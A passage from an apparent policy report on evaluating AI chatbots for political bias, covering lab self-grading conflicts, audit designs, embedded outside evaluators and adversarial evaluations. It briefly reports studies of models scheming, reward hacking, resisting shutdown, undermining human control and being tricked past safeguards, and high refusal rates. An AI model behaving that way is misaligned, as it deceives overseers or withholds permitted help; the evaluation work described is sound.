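The models could search the web, and Parikh later repeated 30 races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, so its preference for Republicans seems to have come from what it searched for and found. Parikh also noticed that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (units of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see. Those may have included instructions from xAI, but nobody outside the company knows.

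OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the interface for software developers and that ordinary users do not see this behaviour. The consumer apps of both companies, which most people use, refused to recommend a candidate, though Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple workarounds.

### Outsiders disagree about Grok

Grok is the clearest example of how far the method can affect the result:

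| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Hall's survey, late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 (Grok 4) | 96% even-handed |
| Forum AI, May 2026 (Grok 4.3) | Failures leaned right four times as often as left |
| Washington Post, June 2026 (Grok 4.3) | 40% of answers entirely left-leaning, fewer entirely right-leaning |
| Chalmers, autumn 2026 (Grok 4.3) | Unlike the other models on migration, crime and gender |
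| Convovo, October 2026 (Grok 4.7) | Chose Republicans 92% of the time |

Some of the change in Grok since 2025 is probably real. Brookings found that it was the only one of the seven chatbots tested to have shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. But Forum AI and the Post tested the same version of Grok within about two months of each other and found that it leaned in opposite directions, so either test alone would have given readers a confident but incomplete answer. Forum AI used thousands of prompts, let the model search the web and set no 30-word limit.

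### What the outsiders have to gain

None of these testers sells a rival chatbot, but most have interests of their own. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in the article. The partnership doesn't appear to have helped OpenAI, whose model did worst. Jeff Bezos, who bought the Post in 2013, founded Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Claude did better than GPT-5.5 in both the Post's test and Forum AI's, so the Post's ownership isn't needed to explain the result. Like any newspaper, the Post also has an interest in striking stories, and a finding that most chatbots are one-sided makes a better headline than a finding that results depend on the word limit.

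Hall's interests have changed since the original survey. In 2025 he disclosed that, besides his work for Meta, he was a paid adviser to a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm. The Hoover Institution now describes his eight years of work for Meta as past and lists Forum AI among the organisations he advises. It also reports that Anthropic used another of his tests, on whether models resist authoritarian requests, to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Hall's argument against self-grading does not depend on these ties, but Forum AI sells an alternative to self-grading.

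Forum AI has the most direct commercial interest. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company charges a monthly fee for evaluations and offers AI companies new training data. It raised $3 million from investors led by Lerer Hippeau, including the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with the chatbots in NewsBench. Both founders used to work at Meta, and some of the experts own shares in the start-up. The conference organiser HumanX describes Forum AI's customers as AI labs, other businesses and government contractors that have to meet new requirements on bias.

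A company that sells evaluations benefits when the public thinks chatbots are unreliable, but it may lose a customer if it embarrasses that customer's model. Forum AI's publicity shows signs of the first incentive. It opens with the claim that a chatbot's answer about the midterms has a 90% chance of a material flaw, meaning a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation of foreign state media. Across all topics, about 30% of answers contained an error, under a quarter failed on neutrality and 15% cited state media, so at most about 70% had any of these flaws. Answers about elections may be much worse than the rest, but the announcement gives too few figures to check.

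Other testers have political commitments or something to sell:

- Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* comes from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank whose stated aims include individual liberty and economic opportunity. It nevertheless criticises the crude quizzes that helped to establish the claim of left-wing bias.
- The conservative site Hot Air promoted a study by the group Just Facts under the headline *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026), which accuses leading chatbots of political falsehoods.
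- The writer Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, which gives chatbots the Political Compass every day. Lott publishes every answer, so readers can judge them for themselves.
- Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* doubles as a demonstration of the company's testing software. It ordered models to take a definite stance and used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader.

The academic teams have less financial interest in the results. The Chalmers researchers list a Swedish research programme and a charitable fund as their funders, and no AI company. Academics still benefit from surprising results, but a finding that five out of six chatbots stay in the political middle seems unlikely to attract much attention.

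### Is the gap a sponsor effect?

Labs and independent testers used different questions, settings and definitions of bias, and often tested different versions of the models, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of a lab's conflict of interest.

The rankings are a little more informative and give some support to Anthropic's test. Anthropic put Gemini first and Claude ahead of GPT-5. The Post and Forum AI later found the same order among newer models from the three companies, and Westwood's survey also found Google's models the least slanted. The main disagreement is over Grok, which Anthropic rated more highly than most outsiders would. If self-interest had determined the ranking, we would expect Anthropic to have rated its rivals too harshly, but it seems to have rated Grok generously. Self-interest could still have influenced Anthropic's choice of measure, on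 which its own model scores well above 90%.

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with outsiders' results. It reported that its models stayed close to its objectivity standard on neutral and mildly slanted questions, but OpenAI's models showed the strongest left-wing lean in Westwood's original survey, the Post's test and Forum AI's test. Different definitions of bias explain less of this gap, because OpenAI also counts one-sided coverage as bias. Even without the Post's instructions, a third of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

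A sponsor effect is therefore more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but there are other explanations. OpenAI tested GPT-5, not GPT-5.5, and it says that the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Swedish study also found OpenAI's model unusually neutral. Changing the instructions alone moved GPT-5.5's score by 46 points, so a sponsor effect of five or ten points could easily go undetected in these comparisons.

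## Which third-party arrangements would reduce the conflict?

Replacing a lab's test with an outsider's reduces the conflict only if the lab cannot steer the outsider. That depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator can see, who sets the questions, and who can stop or edit the report. A lab may give up control of one of these and keep another, for example by promising never to edit a report but hiring only evaluators whose methods suit its model.

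### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). 3ie, a research funder that supported the work, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

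Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

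The researchers put 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| What the auditor could see | Three visits a year, arranged in advance | The same |
| Who set the questions | Regulations, with a limit for each pollutant | The same |
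| Who received the report | The plant and the regulator | The same |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% |

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the team sent the same colleges, unannounced, to some of the plants still under it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for 73% of the plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

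Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants they were assigned than at plants that hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mainly because the worst polluters released cleaner waste water. These plants presumably expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

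Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

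### What an AI audit could copy

A lab that hires its own bias auditor is in much the same position as a plant under the old system. Someone else could assign the auditor, pay a fixed fee and check a sample of the work. If an auditor changed ten grades to please a lab, and a second team regraded a random 20% of the answers, the team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of regrading at least one of the ten. One odd grade proves little, because honest graders often disagree, but a consistent tilt towards the lab would show up in a large sample.

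Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered than the new system could use. Few organisations can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous, but evaluators of political bias should be easier to find, because universities, a newspaper and several companies have already tested models for it.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. Regulations specified what Gujarat's auditors had to measure and set a limit for each pollutant, so the plants had no control over what counted as pollution. Labs define bias in their own tests, and repeating the grading would not correct a definition that favors them. An AI audit therefore also needs someone other than the lab to define bias.

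Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of those that later submitted audits. An honest bias score will change a lab's behaviour only if customers or officials act on it. The 80% improvement also doesn't predict how much AI testing would improve, because some of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings, and nobody has shown that an AI lab or its evaluators did so.

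### Raters paid by the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers often pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the consequences. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt sold to investors). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, differences in company-wide methods are unlikely to explain the gap.

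Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with the money involved.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made companies pay credit rating agencies upfront. Paying upfront makes it harder to reward an agency only for a good rating, but a company can still take its next rating elsewhere. Similarly, a lab that paid its bias auditor in advance but chose an auditor each year could still replace one whose findings it disliked.

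Another possibility is to charge the people who rely on the rating. For AI, businesses and government agencies that buy models could share the cost of an audit. Buyers have less reason than a lab to want a good score, but a government buyer may have political preferences about the result.

### How independent are the evaluators of 2026?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both labs had joined a White House accord on independent evaluation.

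Each lab chose its own evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

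METR raises donations, so money is less of a problem for it than it was for Gujarat's auditors. But METR acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, however, the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. There is a good security reason for this, but it leaves the team dependent on Anthropic for its daily work.

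OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the programme was much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had described.

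Limits on access affect what outside evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to undermine human control of them. By early December, Apollo reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo could disclose this because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. That right does not restore the missing access, but it stops an inconclusive assessment from being mistaken for one that found no problems.

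Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An earlier assessment shows how a lab can redact a third-party review without hiding the result. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR published its view that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which was unfavorable to Anthropic. But this is only one case, and METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from those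 models was low.

### Do any of these arrangements cover political bias?

Testing for political bias is not a stated aim of any of these arrangements. METR is assessing risks at Anthropic, and OpenAI says its pilots cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo is looking for subversion.

Transluce's work is the closest to what a bias audit would need. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). The same kind of review could cover OpenAI's political tests. An outsider on site could read the detailed rubric, see the unpublished prompts and find out how many versions of the test OpenAI tried before publishing one.

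Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles those of California and New York, which deal with safety frameworks and serious incidents. An audit would probably cover political bias only if the developer had included it in its own safety framework. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the law will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old audit system.

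Labs are only partly to blame for the lack of a bias audit. Governments and researchers have been more worried about models that help with attacks or escape control, and testing for those risks requires inside access. A bias audit needs inside access mainly to examine real traffic, hidden instructions and unpublished results.

### Registration and full release

Some remedies leave the lab in charge of its test but make its choices easier to see. With pre-registration, for example, a lab would publish its questions, rubric, settings and main measure before testing a new model, then report the result whatever it was. Pre-registration coincided with a much smaller sponsor effect in the drug trials that Oostrom studied.

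Registration would offer weaker protection than it does in medicine. It would be very expensive for a drug company to run a two-year trial in secret and then register it as new, but a lab can run a bias test in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the plan the next morning. Registration would therefore work better if someone outside the lab supplied new prompts after the lab had fixed its plan and finished the model.

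Releasing every prompt, answer and grade would also let outsiders check a score after the lab had retired the model. They can already rerun Anthropic's test, but running it on a newer model does not check the old model's score. With a full release, they could regrade the original answers or count how many failures favoured each side. They still would not learn about tests that the lab had never mentioned.

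### Why disclosure can backfire

The simplest remedy is for a lab to disclose that it tested its own model. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser benefited from a high estimate, the experimenters told the estimator about this incentive.

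Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and estimators earned less.

The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning. A lab could react in the same way, and readers would have the same difficulty as the estimators, because knowing that Claude graded Claude does not tell them how many points to subtract from its score.

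The parallel is limited because the students were dealing with strangers and had no reputation to protect, and the estimators could not open the jars. A lab's disclosure is more useful when the lab also publishes its test materials.

### Secret questions that readers can check later

Secret questions like Forum AI's keep labs from training on them, but readers cannot see whether they are fair.

An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both secret and public questions by publishing a hash of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the code, but changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. Anyone can therefore recalculate the hash from the released questions and confirm that they haven't changed.

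*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes a similar system for grades. A grader model commits to a hash of its score before it is told which model wrote the answer. The system adds a secret random string to the score before hashing it, because there are only a few possible scores and someone could otherwise hash each one and look for a match. The system would record the hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, but a dated post in a public archive would probably be enough for an annual audit.

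Their evidence that graders need such discipline is weak. They compared scores given with and without the writer's name on 58 questions. In their two summary tables, only 3 of 36 combinations of grader and writer showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Hiding names is still worth doing, even if it helps only a little, because it takes almost no effort.

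A hash proves that the questions did not change, but it doesn't show that they were good. An evaluator could prepare five sets, publish five hashes and later reveal only the set with the most striking result, so it should have to register one set for each audit. Each audit also needs new questions, because the lab may have a copy of any that pass through its servers.

### Cost, confidentiality and repeat business

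Independent evaluation can be expensive. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work, including risk assessments with AI companies, could use about $5 million in 2026. A bias audit should cost much less, since it doesn't need a large technical team or months inside a lab. For example, paying 2,000 people $10 each to rate 20 answers apiece would produce 40,000 ratings for $20,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and running the models.

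It is less clear who would fund the evaluations in the long run. Money raised for the study funded the central pool in Gujarat, so the experiment did not test a permanent source of funds. Labs could pay into a pool in proportion to their revenue, as long as paying gave them no say over the evaluator. Officials who buy AI might support the idea, since all of the more than 20 public procurement professionals Hickok interviewed wanted evaluations to be independent.

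Confidentiality is a stronger objection when evaluators need secret technical details. METR (2026) handles this by sorting information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR, and limiting who knows what. A bias audit needs few such secrets. The most sensitive material is users' conversations, but an auditor would not have to read them. The auditor could give OpenAI a definition of political bias and a program to apply it. OpenAI would then return only the number of responses checked, how many were political and how many met the definition. Someone would still have to confirm that OpenAI ran the program on a fair sample.

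The need for repeat business is the hardest problem to remove. An evaluator that charges fees wants to be hired again, and a nonprofit that charges nothing may still want to be given access again. Rotating evaluators is not enough, because Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and still had this problem. Under random assignment, an evaluator cannot win its next job by pleasing a lab, though its staff might still hope to work at one. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include cooling-off periods, which could reduce that incentive.

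Publishing the evidence also reduces the need to trust the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that opaque judgments are a poor basis for safety standards because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The same is true of measuring political bias. Political prompts and answers are rarely dangerous to publish, so readers can see the evidence and disagree with the evaluator's definition of bias.

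### When the tester is a government

A government can pay for tests without needing a lab's business, and it can compel a lab to cooperate, but it may also want a particular answer. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute, reported that the Chinese company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did.

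The finding may well be correct, because Chinese rules require chatbots to respect the state's political line and the American models faced the same questions. But a test of whether models repeat one government's narratives cannot show whether they repeat another's. The American government, which ran the test, also wants American companies to win. When the centre published the results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

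The evaluation followed from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the administration also told the standards institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. An agency that takes such instructions could run a technically sound test of American chatbots, but many Democrats would have little reason to accept its definition of neutrality. Republicans would have the same complaint under a Democratic president. A government could more safely pay for the audit, or require one, and let others write the questions and the report.

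### A minimum specification for a political bias audit

An audit that met the following conditions would deal with most of the ways in which a lab can influence its own score:

1. **Choice of evaluator.** A body that no lab controls picks the evaluator at random from a qualified pool. The lab can object only to a specific conflict of interest.
2. **Payment.** The evaluator gets a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the work, whatever the result.
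3. **Access.** The evaluator tests the product that the public uses, with its normal system prompt, and the lab reports any change made during the test. The lab also supplies counts from real traffic.
4. **Questions.** Neither the lab nor the government writes the questions or defines bias. The evaluator reports results under at least two definitions, such as equal help and perceived slant, and says which side the failures favour.
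5. **Registration.** Before testing, the evaluator publishes its plan and a hash of one set of new prompts.
6. **Grading.** Graders do not know which model wrote an answer. People from across the political spectrum rate a random sample, as a check on any AI graders.
7. **Repeat checks.** A second team, also assigned at random, repeats at least 20% of the work.
8. **Publication.** The report appears on a date fixed in advance. The lab may point out errors and remove trade secrets, but not scores, and the evaluator says what kind of material is missing and whether it matters.
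9. **Release.** The evaluator publishes all the prompts, answers and grades with the report.

The number of prompts an audit needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If one model is truly even-handed on 95% of pairs and another on 97%, the audit needs about 1,500 pairs for each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That assumes the pairs are independent, and giving both models the same prompts could reduce the number. An audit with only 200 pairs could identify a model that failed a third of them, but it should not be used to rank top models whose scores are this close.

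Labs could adopt the conditions on registration, publication and release for their own tests now, but the conditions on choice and payment require someone else to run the pool.

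## Could political opponents and rival labs test models together?

If neither the labs nor the government should define political bias, people who disagree about it could define it together. Liberals and conservatives could agree on the questions and scoring before seeing any results, and so could rival labs. Neither side could then pick a test because it produces the result they want, and both would find it harder to dismiss the outcome.

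Scientists call this an adversarial collaboration. Applied to AI models, it becomes an adversarial evaluation, a test that parties with opposed interests design or judge jointly. (AI researchers also use "adversarial" for tests with provocative prompts, which is a different idea.)

### How scientific opponents share a test

The best-known example began with a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because everyone who is both is a bank teller. Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance. Ralph Hertwig suspected the wording of a later version, which asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". That could mean women who are both, or it could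 mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" usually does.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes experiments that Hertwig and Kahneman ran together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of trading critical articles. They agreed to test a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a category, and different students judged each category. A higher estimate for the combination than for bank tellers alone showed the error. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman that it would remain.

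| Experiment | Unrelated categories each student also judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. The error disappeared when Hertwig removed the unrelated category, and returned when Kahneman added several unrelated ones. Both men accepted that comparing categories makes the error more likely, which neither had predicted. They still disagreed about why, and each wrote his own interpretation.

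Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) later repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again with the Linda story but found no support for Hertwig's explanation. A second story, about a man called James, did not produce the error, so FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

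Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a protocol. Several of its rules would suit a test of AI models:

- Before the study, each side says which results would change its mind, and the arbiter records the predictions.
- Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
- The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
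- The opponents write a joint report, with separate discussions of limited length where they still disagree.

They thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar project in 1988.

Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) explain in *Keep your enemies close* that open data and similar reforms impose some discipline but cannot stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect a favourite theory. Working with an opponent can prevent this, because both sides have to agree on the definitions.

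### What happens when the dispute is political

Some psychologists had found that people share less false news after a reminder about accuracy. A rival group wrote to a journal in 2022 that such reminders had "little to no effect" on Republicans. The two groups then jointly analysed 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants, in 70 different ways. Their paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024), reports that reminders improved Republicans' decisions about what to share in all 70 analyses. The effect was significantly weaker for Republicans than for Democrats in only half of them.

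The project therefore settled whether reminders work on Republicans, but not whether they work less well. The analyses that the critics had named in advance as most important to them mostly confirmed their view that reminders help Republicans less. In *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024), Gordon Pennycook, from the original team, said "we did not really come to an agreement" on this point.

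Another project asked whether conservatives are slower than liberals to change their beliefs when the evidence changes. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested three competing theories on 6,181 Americans. Conservatives were more rigid on average, but the link was weak. A joint test of chatbots could easily produce a similar result, too qualified for either side to use as a slogan.

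*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponents, though five thought their opponents should have changed their views more. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but 27 said they would do it again.

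These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied, and Tetlock and Clark have promoted adversarial collaboration for years. The arbiters' accounts are more useful because arbiters watched both sides make decisions. They could see that each team, working alone, might have made choices that led to confident and contradictory conclusions. Labs and their critics are in a similar position, since each publishes results from a test it designed alone.

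### Rival labs testing each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, describes its half. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- whether they put a developer's instructions above a user's
- whether users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards
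- how often they made things up
- whether they schemed.

The exercise also covered flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Political bias was not one of OpenAI's four areas, and PYMNTS does not mention it as a subject of the exercise.

The results did not always favour the lab that ran the test. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did best when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse.

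A lab's test can even favour its rival. For one part of the exercise, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which testers had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in the same way, so OpenAI warned against a strict comparison. A political test built around topics where ChatGPT shows bias would favour Claude for the same reason.

Labs that swap models also still judge them by their own definitions. On OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI said that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness. A user who would rather have no answer than a false one could reasonably prefer Claude's behaviour.

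The exercise fell short of an adversarial collaboration because the labs used their internal tests with few changes, and did not design a shared test or agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Anthropic has already run its own political bias test on GPT-5, so OpenAI could start by running its own on Claude. The next step would be for the labs to write a test together and have an arbiter hold the data.

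Rivals have a reason to look hard for each other's faults, but regular testing could weaken it. If Anthropic embarrassed OpenAI one year, OpenAI could do the same to Anthropic the next, so both might prefer mild reports. Both would also lose if the public decided that all chatbots were biased. Nobody can tell from the 2025 results whether either lab held back. Fixing the test in advance and giving the data to an arbiter would make it harder for the labs to protect each other, though they could still agree on an easy test.

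### Approval from both sides

Political opponents have less reason than labs to protect each other. Stray and colleagues use the disagreement between opponents to define neutrality, so that nobody has to decide what a neutral answer should contain. For a given question, let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's approval scores from the two sides of the issue. The researchers first discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

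Discarding the beaten answers matters because an answer can have a small gap and still be bad. An answer that scores 0.2 with both sides has no gap, but one that scores 0.60 and 0.65 is better for both sides. If the possible answers vary smoothly enough, the best answer by this rule is also the one whose lower score, min(s₁, s₂), is highest.

The study covered 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, with ten prompts on each. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave both sides equal space. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A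 score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved.

About 45% of the participants were conservatives and 40% were liberals, and the researchers had to raise pay to find enough conservatives. They sorted people by their view on each issue rather than by party, so a conservative who opposed the death penalty counted on the liberal side of that issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower of the two, averaged over issues | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
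|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Conservative (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0 |

Averaging all the raters' scores would hide much of this. Each one-sided answer averages 0.61 across the two sides, about the same as Grok, even though one side disliked it. The average also depends on who the raters are. With these scores, the liberal answer would beat the balanced one if liberals made up more than about 78% of the raters. A lab that relied on mostly liberal raters could therefore train a model to take sides while its average approval rose.

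The score has to be worked out issue by issue because overall averages can hide a model's leans. Grok's averages are almost equal, but only because it leans left on some issues and right on others, and these leans cancel out. The lower-of-two column counts both leans against it. Grok does much better on a different kind of test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used AI graders to check whether models treat matched left-wing and right-wing subjects alike, and a version of Grok 4.1 beat every other leading model they tested. The two results are compatible because a model can treat both sides alike and still write answers that neither side likes much.

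On average, people's approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their side. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". But when the researchers asked whether answers were fair, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower than one-sided answers that agreed with the rater. An audit based on fairness ratings would therefore show almost no penalty for balance, so the opponents should also agree on which question to ask raters.

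The Center for Human-Compatible AI and a Google research programme helped fund the study, and one of the five authors works for Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were among the models tested. Hiding the models' names from participants limited any favouritism, and Gemini's ordinary answers did slightly worse than Claude's. The researchers also had an interest in the result because they were testing their own definition with a balanced answer they had designed.

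### A test with two panels

Stray and colleagues let both sides judge the answers, but the researchers chose the issues and prompts. That choice can be contentious. Phan and colleagues, for example, treat Islam as a left-wing subject and Christianity as its right-wing counterpart, and many believers would object to both labels. A fuller adversarial evaluation would have the opponents write the questions as well. It might work like this, with invented numbers:

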